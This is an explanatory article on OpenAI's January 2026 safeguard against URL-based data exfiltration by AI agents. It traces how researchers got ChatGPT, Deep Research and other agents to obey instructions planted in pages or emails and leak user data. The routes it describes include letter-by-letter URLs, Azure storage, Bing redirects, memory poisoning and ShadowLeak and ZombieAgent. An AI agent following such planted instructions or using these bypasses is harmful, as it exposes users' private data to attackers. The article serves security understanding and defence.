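# OpenAI's January 2026 warning about malicious links and AI agents

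## How can an AI agent give away private data by opening a link?

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI described in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* how an attacker can steal a user's private data by tricking ChatGPT into opening a web address that contains the data. As a safeguard, OpenAI said, ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if an independent crawler, a program that scans public web pages, has already seen that exact address.

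An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a user, for example by opening web pages, reading email or using other software. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines such a system as consisting of at least one generative AI model and software that gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them. A chatbot that only writes replies can mislead its reader, but when the same model can fetch a page or search a mailbox, its output also triggers requests to other people's computers, often many in one task and, as NIST notes, sometimes with little or no human oversight.

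### What a URL carries

A URL is a full web address, including any text after the site's name. MDN's *What is a URL?*, a reference page for web developers, describes its parts. The domain, such as www.example.com, identifies the server, the computer that hosts the site. The path comes next. In the early days of the web it gave a file's location on the server, but today it is mostly a label that the server interprets however its owner chooses. After a question mark there may be parameters, which are pairs of a name and a value, and each server has its own rules for handling them. An ordinary search on MDN's own site, for example, puts the search word in the URL as a parameter.

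When a browser or an agent opens a URL, it sends the server a request that includes the path and parameters. It doesn't send any text after a # sign, which marks a spot within the page. Websites commonly record these requests in a server log, typically one line each, with the visitor's network address, the time, the path and parameters, and a code for whether the server found anything to return.

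A server can log a request even if the requested page doesn't exist. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore make up a URL on it and read whatever data an agent adds to the end. HTTPS doesn't prevent this, because it hides the request from eavesdroppers along the way but not from the attacker's server, which receives it.

### One leak from start to finish

OpenAI's post illustrates the problem with the placeholder URL `https://attacker.example/collect?data=<something private>`. The domain belongs to the attacker, the path is arbitrary, and the `data` parameter could contain an email address or the title of a document.

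1. The agent has access to something private. The user may have mentioned it earlier in the chat, or may have set up a connector, a link between the assistant and an account elsewhere such as Gmail.
2. The user asks for something harmless. Along the way the agent reads a page, an email or a file in which an attacker has planted instructions for AI systems, perhaps in a form that a human reader would not see.
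3. The model treats those instructions as part of its task and writes the private item into the slot in the URL.
4. The agent opens the finished URL, and the request goes to the attacker's server.
5. The attacker looks at the server log and reads the value.

The attack works even if the page is blank, because the agent has already sent the data in its request for the page. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, since the agent handles this URL like any other. OpenAI calls this class of attack URL-based data exfiltration. "Exfiltration" is the security term for getting data out.

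The chat can look normal during a leak. The model may give a competent summary of the page the user asked about and never mention the private data. To display an image on a page or in a chat, software has to request the image's URL. If the agent's answer contains an image whose URL holds the stolen data, displaying the answer is enough to send it.

Link previews, the small cards with a title and thumbnail that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram add below a link, have the same effect. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the AI security research company PromptArmor, points out that building a preview takes the same type of request as a click. If an attacker gets an agent to write a link containing private data into a chat, the preview can send that data to the attacker's log as soon as the agent replies. Without previews, the attacker would typically have to wait for the user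 to click the link. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, was vulnerable in its default Telegram configuration, and that switching previews off stopped the data from reaching its test site.

The machine that makes the request affects who could notice it. In a client-side leak, the request comes from the user's app or browser, as when a chat window loads an image, and an employer that monitors its network might spot it. In a service-side leak, the AI company's servers make the request, so it never crosses the customer's network.

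The best-known service-side case is ShadowLeak, a flaw that the security firm Radware (2025) found in Deep Research, the ChatGPT agent that carries out long research tasks. Radware's researchers sent the user an email, and when the agent processed the mailbox, it sent private data to the attacker from OpenAI's cloud. The researchers contrasted this with earlier work, which had relied on images loading on the user's side (Paganini, 2025, *ShadowLeak*). OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. Radware, which sells network security, called such leaks nearly impossible for the business customer to detect. That seems right, though OpenAI was presumably better placed to detect them because its servers made the requests.

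Radware also called ShadowLeak a zero-click attack, because the victim never had to open the email or click anything in it. But the user still has to ask the assistant to work on material that includes the malicious email, and even then the attack may fail. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an emailed attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. It worked in half of the tests in which the user asked for deep research on that day's emails, a high enough rate to be useful to an attacker who can email thousands of people.

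### Why a model obeys text on a web page

In step three, the agent follows a stranger's instructions, which nobody designed it to do. This technique, called prompt injection, places instructions in a page, email or file to make an AI system do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares it to phishing, except that the attacker tricks a model instead of a person. Unlike jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules, prompt injection is an attack on the user.

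Security specialists often call prompt injection "indirect" when the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something that the system will later read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV so that a recruiter's screening software approves it. David C attributes the problem to how language models work. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the fetched web page as one run of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and predicts which token comes next. Nothing in the model sorts the text into commands to carry out and material to read.

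Engineers have fixed versions of this flaw in older technologies. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could control the switch by whistling the right tone. In the 1980s a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases have a similar fix for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input such as a website form. Parameterised queries ensure that the database never runs the user's input as a command.

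David C argues that language models have no such cure because they have no separate channel for commands, so prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely has. Developers do mark outside text with labels and warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful but not a hard security boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence about why the labels fail. Chat models receive text under role labels, so a fetched web page is marked as tool output and the user's request is marked as the user's. The researchers trained small classifiers on models' internal activity to identify which role a model represents a piece of text as having. Text that sounded like a user registered mostly as the user's, even under the tool label. Across 1,000 attempts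 to make agents send data out, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This is a correlation, but it fits well with David C's account, in which the label is one more cue in the text and the page's style, which an attacker can control, is a stronger one.

### The lethal trifecta

Prompt injection alone does not steal anything. An attacker who plants text in an apartment listing might get an agent to recommend a worse apartment, which is a nuisance, but no data has gone anywhere. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out what theft requires. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, named three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

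- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

The theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. An agent without access to private data has nothing to give away, even if it follows the attacker's instructions completely. If the agent reads only material that its user wrote or trusts, the attacker has no way to instruct it. And if it cannot send anything out, it may follow the planted instructions and even assemble the private data, but it cannot pass that data to the attacker.

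OpenAI's engineers use a similar two-part scheme. An attacker needs a "source", which is a way to influence the system, and a "sink", which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link.

Useful agents tend to have all three capabilities. A tool that opens web pages provides two of them, because it can read a hostile page and also send data out through the URLs it requests. An ordinary chat assistant with this tool and a memory of the user's past conversations has all three.

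The ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to give up. An assistant remains useful if it can read the user's email and the web but cannot contact arbitrary addresses, whereas losing access to either the email or the web would make it much less useful. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, calls sending data out by far the easiest to restrict. Companies seem to have reached the same view. His 2025 post lists fourteen products and features in which he had seen the problem between April 2023 and February 2025, from ChatGPT and Google Bard to Slack and xAI's Grok. He says the makers promptly fixed almost all of the cases he knew of, usually by closing the route through which data left. Closing it completely is difficult because, as Willison observes, a tool can pass data out if it can make a web request, load an image or merely offer the user a link to click.

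A developer might prefer to keep all three capabilities and make the model immune to planted instructions. Recent models are much closer to that. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a running collection on his blog, Willison reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. The testers tried 72 prompt injection scenarios on coding agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest Claude models in "auto mode", where software approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. An Anthropic employee suggested that the company should have titled its article "defeating the lethal trifecta".

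That is a striking improvement on the models of 2023, which often followed any instruction they came across, but it is still some way from immunity. By the usual statistical rule, no successes in 720 tries is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, or higher if tries within the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Attackers can also use scenarios other than the 72 tested. Willison would like more independent confirmation before believing that the problem is solved, and he has long argued that even 99% is a failing grade in security, because an adversary will look for the remaining 1%. A limit on what the agent can send holds even if the model is fooled, so it is worth having even when the model is very good.

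### Three things called a "malicious link"

News coverage of OpenAI's announcement used the phrase "malicious link" loosely, and at least three different attacks go by that name.

The leak described above happens when the agent fills in a URL template with private data and opens the resulting URL, which carries the data out. The site's reputation is a poor guide to whether a link is safe, because many reputable sites allow redirects, which send the visitor from one URL to another, possibly on a different site.

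A "malicious link" can also be a link to a page that contains instructions for the agent. The danger is the text the agent reads on the page, and the URL itself may look harmless and contain no private data. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An attacker can use both kinds of link to steal data, one to bring the agent to the planted instructions and another to send the data out.

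A link can also load an attacker's prompt into an AI assistant when a person clicks it. The URL points to the assistant's genuine site but contains the attacker's text, which the assistant receives as though the user had typed it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that one crafted link was enough to make Rovo, the AI assistant of the software company Atlassian, leak company data. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

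OpenAI promises only that its safeguard will prevent the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself", and warns that a page that passes the check may still contain misleading or harmful instructions. A page full of planted text can be public, and a crawler will record its address like any other. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023, notes that the measure described in OpenAI's accompanying technical paper concerns the channel by which data leaves, and that OpenAI makes no claim about prompt injection.

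PYMNTS's *OpenAI Warns Malicious Links Could Undermine Agentic AI*, by contrast, says the warning is about links that embed hidden instructions or deceptive redirects in web content. OpenAI's check applies when an agent is about to request a URL automatically. It is not a general way to keep agents from being misled by the pages they visit, though a reader of that story could easily conclude that it was.

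## What did OpenAI announce in January 2026?

Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell wrote OpenAI's post of 28 January 2026 for ordinary ChatGPT users. They explain how the leak works, why a list of trusted sites doesn't fully prevent it, what ChatGPT checks before it opens a URL, and what warning a user might see. They link to a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, for the technical details.

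The post mostly describes a defence that OpenAI had already built, though news sites presented it as a warning. The main news in January 2026 was the explanation of how the defence works. The post gives no launch date, but Rehberger, who has studied ChatGPT's link protections since 2023, writes on Embrace The Red that OpenAI added further protections around August 2025 and that the paper explains these. OpenAI had introduced a link check called url_safe in December 2023 without making clear how it judged links, and Rehberger had worked out parts of it by experiment.

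In its 2025 introduction to prompt injection, OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT would ask them to approve certain links, especially on websites that have opted out of being catalogued by OpenAI. It had also promised later posts with more technical detail about its protections.

Attackers can read papers too, which is a reason to keep such rules secret, but secrecy hadn't hidden much. In 2023 Rehberger guessed that ChatGPT might be looking up image URLs in the index of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. OpenAI has now described a similar design that uses its own index. Researchers who know the rule can also work out where it should fail, instead of probing blindly. According to Rehberger, OpenAI itself acknowledges in the paper that an attacker could still spell out data with URLs that are already public.

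Rehberger welcomed the paper and called the new protections a significant improvement, though not a complete fix. One of his remaining worries is that a developer at OpenAI who doesn't know about the check could build a feature that skips it. He says this is a common problem for security teams.

The January post says only that the safeguards apply when "ChatGPT (and agentic experiences)" retrieve web content. Spânu and Shadwell were more specific in OpenAI's post of 11 March 2026, where they call the safeguard Safe Url. They say it also covers navigations and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, and searches and navigations in Deep Research. The small applications that the agent creates and uses through ChatGPT Canvas and ChatGPT Apps run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that can detect unexpected communications and ask for the user's consent. The list only partly answers Rehberger's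 concern that a single feature inside a product might lack the check, because it names whole products.

### What the guarantee covers

Spânu and Shadwell say the safeguards aim at "one specific guarantee", which is to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL when it fetches something. The guarantee does not cover leaks by other routes.

The word "quietly" limits OpenAI's claim. If ChatGPT can't verify a URL, it may warn the user. If the user approves the link anyway, the URL's contents still go to the site, but the user has had a chance to stop that.

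The other limit is that the guarantee covers only data in the URL itself. An agent that can send email could also give away private data in a message. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical malicious email that tricks an agent into forwarding the user's tax documents to an attacker. A URL check would not prevent this, because the documents are sent in the email. OpenAI handles that case separately by having the agent ask for confirmation before it sends an email.

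"Guarantee" is also stronger than OpenAI's reasoning supports. Its principle is that a URL which is public independently of any user's conversation is "much less likely" to contain that user's private data, which is a sensible claim about probability. Elsewhere in the post, Spânu and Shadwell write more cautiously of reducing the risk.

They also list four things that the safeguards do not guarantee:

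- That the content of a page is trustworthy. An agent could open a public page, find a made-up statistic there and repeat it to the user.
- That a site won't try "social engineering", which means manipulating people, for example by posing as their bank to get a password.
- That a page is free of misleading or harmful instructions. This includes prompt injection.
- That browsing is safe in every possible sense.

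OpenAI relies on its other defences for these risks. The post mentions product controls, monitoring, red-teaming (in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses), and measures that make the model more resistant to prompt injection. Spânu and Shadwell call the URL check "one layer" among these and expect attackers to keep adapting.

In March OpenAI explained how the layers work together. The attacks it sees against ChatGPT most often try to get the assistant to send secret information from a conversation to a malicious third party. Most of the attacks it knows of fail because its safety training leads the agent to refuse. Safe Url is for cases in which the attacker has convinced the agent. OpenAI calls these cases rare but doesn't say how many there are.

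The March post also describes Safe Url as a way to detect when information from the conversation would go to a third party. According to the more precise January description, ChatGPT checks whether a URL is already public, not whether it contains private information. An article published a minute ago might not be in the index yet, in which case the check would treat its URL as unverified even though the URL contains nothing about the user.

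### The weeks before the post

In its post about Atlas on 22 December 2025, just over five weeks earlier, OpenAI reported a security update to the browser's agent, including a model trained against newly discovered prompt injection attacks. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees, which hold every time however the model responds, difficult.

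In the January post, OpenAI takes a different approach to the same problem. It can apply the same rule to every URL the agent tries to open, even though it can't promise that its model will recognise every malicious email.

Between the two posts, on 8 January, Radware (2026) disclosed ZombieAgent, a successor to ShadowLeak that also made ChatGPT send out private data from OpenAI's own servers. Radware said that OpenAI had already fixed the problem on 16 December, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Radware also scheduled a webinar for 20 January on new ChatGPT vulnerabilities that, according to its title, "Let Data Theft Continue (and Spread)".

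OpenAI's post came eight days after that webinar and may have been a reply to it, but little besides the timing supports that. Spânu and Shadwell don't mention Radware, ZombieAgent or any other incident. If Rehberger has the date right, OpenAI had also been running the protections described in the paper for months. In that case, the publicity may have affected when OpenAI chose to explain them, but it can't have been the reason for building them.

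### How the press reported it

PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments and commerce, headlined its story "OpenAI Warns Malicious Links Could Undermine Agentic AI". Parts of the story are accurate. It says that OpenAI distinguishes links already on the public web from links that first appear in a conversation, that the user may have to decide whether to open an unverified link, and that the safeguards don't remove all risk.

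The report also contains several errors. The least important is the date, which PYMNTS gives as "Wednesday (Jan. 29)". That Wednesday was 28 January, the date on OpenAI's post.

A more serious mistake is the statement that OpenAI's agents "are trained to distinguish" between the two kinds of link. In the post, the distinction comes from a lookup in the crawler's index. Well-written planted text can sometimes overcome a model's training and convince it that a URL is harmless, but the URL still won't be in the index. Training would also be a poor way to make the distinction, because a model can't reliably know which of the web's billions of URLs were public this morning.

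PYMNTS may have mixed up two of OpenAI's defences. OpenAI trains its models to resist prompt injection, as the December post describes at length. The link check is separate from that training and is meant to work even when the model fails.

PYMNTS also attributes to OpenAI the claims that links are a core security risk for agents, "on par with prompts and permissions", and that malicious links are becoming one of the most exploitable surfaces. The post contains neither claim. Spânu and Shadwell present the leak as "one specific class of attacks" and don't rank it against others. The ranking is a reasonable opinion, and OpenAI came somewhat closer to it in March, when it listed following a link among the actions that can become dangerous once an attacker has influenced an agent. PYMNTS mixes OpenAI's guidance with its own commentary and consumer surveys, so it's hard for readers to tell which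 views are OpenAI's.

In the January post, OpenAI describes a safeguard for URLs that the agent is about to fetch. It may ask the user first or tell the agent to try a different website. PYMNTS reports a much broader requirement for human approval, covering any action with elevated risk, including any task that could expose private information or "initiate a meaningful action". Atlas does ask for confirmation before purchases and emails, but OpenAI described that in December as a separate protection.

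Other sites repeated these claims and in places strengthened them. COINTURK FINANCE's *OpenAI Highlights Security Threats Posed by Malicious Links in AI Systems* presents the line about prompts and permissions and a sentence about human approval as direct quotations from OpenAI. Both match the wording of the PYMNTS report but do not appear in OpenAI's post. The article also says the precautions impede malware, which OpenAI's post never mentions.

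*Why malicious links are emerging as a systemic risk for agentic AI*, Rolfe's article for a payments-industry site, repeats both the ranking and the claim about training. Rolfe also writes that OpenAI warns of attackers "increasingly exploiting" agents' readiness to follow links, which would mean that such attacks are happening and becoming more common. But in the January post, OpenAI says only that an attacker "can try" to trick a model in this way. It reports no victims and no figures on how often anyone has attempted it.

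### What the headline leaves out

Avoiding known bad links, as people do with phishing, isn't enough to prevent this attack, though the PYMNTS headline alone would probably suggest otherwise. The agent completes the harmful URL itself, so the URL doesn't exist until the theft is under way, and nobody could have put it on a list of dangerous links beforehand. A list could include the attacker's domain, but only after someone had identified it, and new domains are cheap. OpenAI therefore checks whether a URL is already public instead of whether it is known to be bad.

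OpenAI had known of the danger for almost three years by January 2026, though the headline also makes it sound new. Rehberger emailed his 2023 report to the company because it had no bug bounty programme at the time, and he recalls little interest in fixing the problem.

A reader could also conclude that any page ChatGPT opens by itself must be safe, which the four exclusions in the post rule out.

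According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's warning may tell the user that the link isn't verified, that it may include information from the conversation, and that they should make sure they trust it before going on. It would be a mistake to take this as a sign that the site is malicious. The dialog's title, "Check this link is safe", is vaguer and, like the headline, could encourage that misunderstanding. A user who expects a warning about dangerous sites might recognise the domain and open the link, but a familiar site may redirect to an attacker's. Checking the rest of the URL for anything from the conversation is more useful, though the data may be in a form that is hard to recognise. If something looks off, OpenAI advises users to leave the link unopened and ask ChatGPT for another source or a summary.

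## Why did ChatGPT's earlier link protections fail?

Before OpenAI checked URLs against a public web index, it tried to stop these leaks with url_safe, and later with a rule that ChatGPT could open URLs only exactly as it found them. Researchers got past both. Some used parts of ChatGPT that the protection didn't cover, such as the phone app. Others used URLs that passed the check but led to a server whose log they could read. Most features of the design OpenAI published in January 2026 correspond to one of these failures.

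### The first report

In early April 2023, Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that ChatGPT could leak conversations through images. ChatGPT formats its answers in Markdown, a notation in which a line of text can make the app display an image from a given URL. Instructions planted in a web page could get ChatGPT to write such a line with part of the conversation in the URL. Displaying the answer was then enough to send that part of the conversation to the server at that URL.

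Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, had the same flaw, so Rehberger reported it to Microsoft too. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft fixed it in May 2023 with a Content-Security-Policy header, which a website sends to the browser along with a page. The header can list the sites from which the page may load images. A chatbot that follows planted instructions can still write the attacker's image URL, but the browser won't request it if the site isn't on the list. The fix also generally stopped Bing Chat from loading images.

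OpenAI had no fix until December. In the meantime, ChatGPT gained plugins, web browsing, a tool for running code, and custom versions called GPTs, and Rehberger warned that each one raised the risk. He describes a demonstration from the day before the fix appeared in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. With a volunteer's consent, he ran a GPT built to steal data, and his server received the details of the volunteer's conversation.

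### A check with secret rules

OpenAI chose to check outside images rather than block them all. When an answer contained an image, the ChatGPT web page first sent the image's URL to url_safe, a service on OpenAI's servers that classified it as safe or unsafe. If the service classified the URL as unsafe, the page never requested the image, so the attacker received nothing.

In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, a short note on Rehberger's post of the same title, Willison (2023) welcomed the change but called it "half-baked". He found it odd that OpenAI hadn't simply blocked images from other sites, and he expected that a creative attacker could get data past the filter, for example by hiding it in a filename.

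Rehberger had already done something close to that. He tried 36 image URLs on his own website, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT displayed nine of them. With a separate request for each letter, he could send the word "hi" to his server. This was slow, and OpenAI could have noticed it in its records of url_safe requests. He suggested limiting each answer to one image or a handful, which would make it much harder to send data letter by letter.

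The URL for the letter "a" passed and the one for "d" did not, although both were on the same site and followed the same pattern. A simple list of approved sites would have treated them alike. Rehberger guessed at the time that url_safe was looking images up in a search index. If so, the index may have contained only some of his images, but he couldn't confirm that from outside.

Anyone can read a Content-Security-Policy header and see what it allows, but OpenAI's rules were hidden on its servers, so outsiders could only submit URLs and look for a pattern in the results. Nearly two years later, the security company Tenable was still doing this. Its *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, lists the factors that seemed to affect url_safe's results: how trusted the domain was, whether any subdomain or parameters existed and were trusted, and what the conversation had contained.

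A mixture of factors like this is hard to test, and it could include exceptions that nobody outside the company knows about. Rehberger asked OpenAI to publish the details and said he hoped the decision wasn't left to a language model alone. The rule in the January 2026 post is much easier to test because it depends only on whether a URL is in the index.

### Apps that lacked the check

url_safe ran on OpenAI's servers, but the web page had to ask for its verdict and then obey it. Every other ChatGPT app needed its own code to do the same. The iPhone app didn't have that code in December 2023, so the original attack still worked there. Rehberger suspected that OpenAI had put the step in the web page for speed, because ChatGPT displays an answer while the model is still writing it. He recommended moving the check to the server so that all apps would benefit.

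Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* reports that the macOS app, which OpenAI released in 2024, and the Android app had the same gap. By this time a leak could do more damage, because ChatGPT had gained a memory that carries information from one chat into later ones.

In May 2024, Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report, classifying it as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In June, he sent a full demonstration on the macOS app. After the user looked at one hostile page, ChatGPT stored an instruction in its memory. From then on, the app sent Rehberger's server everything the user typed and every reply from ChatGPT, including in new chats.

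OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the macOS app stopped data from leaving through images, but a web page could still write to ChatGPT's memory. Blocking the image route was a reasonable priority, but anyone who found another way to send data out could use the same technique again, as Radware did a year later.

### Approved sites that an attacker can use

By late 2024, researchers had moved on from apps that lacked the check to URLs that passed it. Rehberger reported several of these URLs to OpenAI in October 2024 and presented some at the Black Hat Europe security conference that year. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* explains one in general terms. url_safe accepted addresses on windows.net, a Microsoft domain used by Azure Blob Storage, the company's cloud file storage service. Anyone can open an account, store an image there and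 read a log of the requests for it.

*AgentFlayer*, by Zenity Labs, the research arm of another security company, describes an attack on connectors that exploits the same weakness. The researchers hid instructions in a document. When a user uploaded it to ChatGPT and asked for a summary, ChatGPT searched the user's Google Drive for API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and sent them out in the URL of an image. url_safe rejected the first address the researchers tried, but the image loaded when they switched to Azure storage.

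Tenable found a different problem with approved sites. url_safe always accepted URLs on bing.com, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's search results usually link to bing.com URLs that forward visitors to the listed pages, so anyone whose site appears in Bing has a bing.com URL that leads to it. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* calls this "essentially an open redirect as a service". url_safe approved a Bing URL that forwarded the request to a site Tenable controlled.

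In the Azure case, the request went to an approved site, but the attacker rented part of it. In the Bing case, the approved site redirected the visitor elsewhere. Either way, OpenAI could tell very little from the site's name about who would receive the request. A shorter list of approved sites would have helped, but large, useful sites are the most likely to offer storage, redirects or other services to the public. A better check has to examine the exact URL and its final destination.

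Adding text to one of the Bing links breaks it, so a single link can't carry information that the attacker doesn't already know. Tenable got around this by having Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT then displayed the links to those pages in the order that spelled out the data, much as in Rehberger's December 2023 test.

Tenable also had to get past a protection unrelated to URLs. It found that ChatGPT used a separate model to read web pages. This model identified itself as SearchGPT and had no access to the user's memories or earlier messages. The separation was sensible because it removed one part of the lethal trifecta, access to private data. But SearchGPT's summary went back into the conversation, where ChatGPT read it. Tenable got SearchGPT to include instructions in its summary, and ChatGPT, which had access to the private data, followed them.

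OpenAI was slow to respond to these reports. Tenable sent the Bing finding on 10 December 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it the same day. Tenable asked for updates six times between then and 4 March 2025. Its timeline records no substantive reply, and the flaw was still open when it published its advisory. In 2025, Rehberger found that some of the URLs he had reported in October 2024 still worked. He asked OpenAI about them repeatedly over the following weeks and had received no update when he published.

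### ShadowLeak and the agent's own requests

url_safe dealt with what ChatGPT showed to the user, such as images and links. An agent can also open a page itself, from OpenAI's servers, without showing anything. Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, had drawn attention to this in June 2024. ChatGPT 4 and 4o would open arbitrary URLs when a user asked, a feature that he said Claude, Bing and Gemini had disabled, and he showed that an attacker could use it to obtain personal data. He also pointed out that an attacker could use the memory feature to have ChatGPT watch for a particular piece of information over time.

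OpenAI addressed the risk when it launched Deep Research. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety document dated 25 February, names the theft of an API key through a URL as an example of what could go wrong. It says that OpenAI does not allow the agent "to navigate to or construct arbitrary URLs", and that this prevents the agent from putting the key in a URL's parameters.

The system card also reports tests of prompt injection, but they provided little evidence about leaks. With OpenAI's safety measures in place, most of the attacks never succeeded, and the highest success rate was 2.6%, for one type of attack that used images. But all the attacks tried to change the agent's answer, for example by making it recommend a website, and none of the tests measured whether the agent would send data to someone.

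Four months later, Radware used its ShadowLeak attack to get Deep Research to do what the system card had ruled out. The agent followed instructions in the researchers' email and took an employee's name and address from another message in the same Gmail account. It then sent them to the researchers' server by opening a URL that contained them. It didn't ask the user first, and nothing appeared on the screen.

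According to Radware, its researchers needed several attempts to get the agent to send out personal data. The agent refused plain requests and sometimes looked up a suspicious URL in a search engine instead of opening it. Even when it tried to open the URL, the request often failed, which the researchers attributed to restrictions that OpenAI applied inconsistently. They eventually found a wording that got the agent to comply, and had it encode the data so that the URL contained a string of characters instead of a readable name.

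Deep Research had protections, but they depended partly on the model's judgement, and repeated attempts could overcome them. The encoding also shows why it is risky to rely on searching URLs for private data. A filter that looks for names and addresses will miss them in a form it doesn't recognise, and there are too many ways to disguise text for a filter to recognise them all. Looking up the URL in a public index avoids this problem because it doesn't require interpreting the URL.

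It is unclear what happened to the restriction described in the system card. Radware says it saw no limits comparable to url_safe on URLs the agent could open directly, and that an attacker could have sent the data anywhere. The system card describes an agent that reads the web and files supplied by the user, whereas Radware tested one with access to a mailbox. OpenAI may have loosened the restriction as it added features, or the restriction may have been weaker from the start than the card suggested. In either case, a URL check protects users only if it also covers requests from OpenAI's own servers.

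Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that passes reports of security flaws to companies, and sent a more reliable version the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware. It acknowledged the problem and marked it resolved on 3 September, and Radware announced the discovery on 18 September.

Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests of its final version of the attack, while OpenAI reported a rate of 50% in March 2026. OpenAI doesn't call the attack ShadowLeak, but it is clearly the same one, because long passages of the email in OpenAI's post match Radware's word for word. Neither company says how many times it ran the test. Radware made several versions of the email, and OpenAI may have tested a less reliable one, or the final one after the model had changed.

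### ZombieAgent and the ban on altering URLs

OpenAI next stopped ChatGPT from altering URLs. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT would open a URL only exactly as provided and refuse to add parameters even when told to. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* presents this as OpenAI's response to attacks like ShadowLeak. That would be consistent with the early August fix, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed the connection.

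The rule is simple and targets the step ShadowLeak depended on. If an agent can't fill in the blank in an attacker's URL, it can't put a name or password there, whether encoded or in plain text.

ZombieAgent got around the earlier protection with an email containing a set of complete URLs, each standing for a letter or digit. ChatGPT opened the ones that spelled out the private data, without changing any of them. None of the URLs contained private data, but the attacker learned it by seeing which ones ChatGPT opened.

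By then this idea was almost two years old. Rehberger had shown a small version of it on the day url_safe appeared, and Tenable had reported another version to OpenAI in December 2024. It's surprising that OpenAI relied on a rule with such a well-known weakness, though the rule may have been a quick fix while it worked on something better.

The ban on altering URLs failed because it didn't depend on who had written them, and an unaltered URL in a stranger's email can still be part of an attack. OpenAI's January 2026 rule requires that a crawler has found the same URL on the public web, independently of the conversation. ZombieAgent's method is still possible under this rule, but it is harder because the attacker now needs a suitable set of URLs that are already in the crawler's index.

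Radware also found a way to make the leak permanent. OpenAI had tried to keep ChatGPT's memory apart from its connectors. Once ChatGPT had used a connector in a chat, it couldn't use memory in the same chat. It also wouldn't open an attacker's URLs from memory. But ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connector afterwards. If a user shared a malicious file, the file could plant a memory that made ChatGPT read the attacker's email and follow its instructions before answering each new message. In another demonstration, the researchers had ChatGPT send out addresses from the user's inbox, so that the attacker's server could email the same attack to those addresses.

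Radware reported all this on 26 September 2025, and Bugcrowd reproduced it four days later. Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again in late October, after Radware asked for an update. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* gives the same date for the fix, but neither account explains what OpenAI changed.

### When did the index check go live?

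Without a date from OpenAI, the answer depends on evidence that is hard to reconcile.

Rehberger gives the most direct account. The measures that Embrace The Red dates to around August 2025 stopped the attacks he had shown at Black Hat and in a series of posts that summer. He also noticed in 2025 that he could no longer see the request to url_safe in the app, which suggests that OpenAI had moved the check to its servers, as he had recommended in 2023.

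ZombieAgent, however, still worked at the end of September. If the index check had applied, ChatGPT should have opened the URLs in Radware's email automatically only if the crawler had already recorded them. Radware doesn't say whether the URLs were public. If they were, the attack could have passed the new check. But the only URL defence Radware describes from that time is the ban on altering URLs, so it seems more likely that the index check didn't yet cover pages ChatGPT opened while working with a user's email.

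Tenable's evidence is weaker. In November 2025, the company wrote that several of its attacks still worked in ChatGPT 5, which OpenAI had released in August, including one it demonstrated that leaks private data through Bing links. But it doesn't say when it repeated the tests, which may have been before OpenAI's changes took effect.

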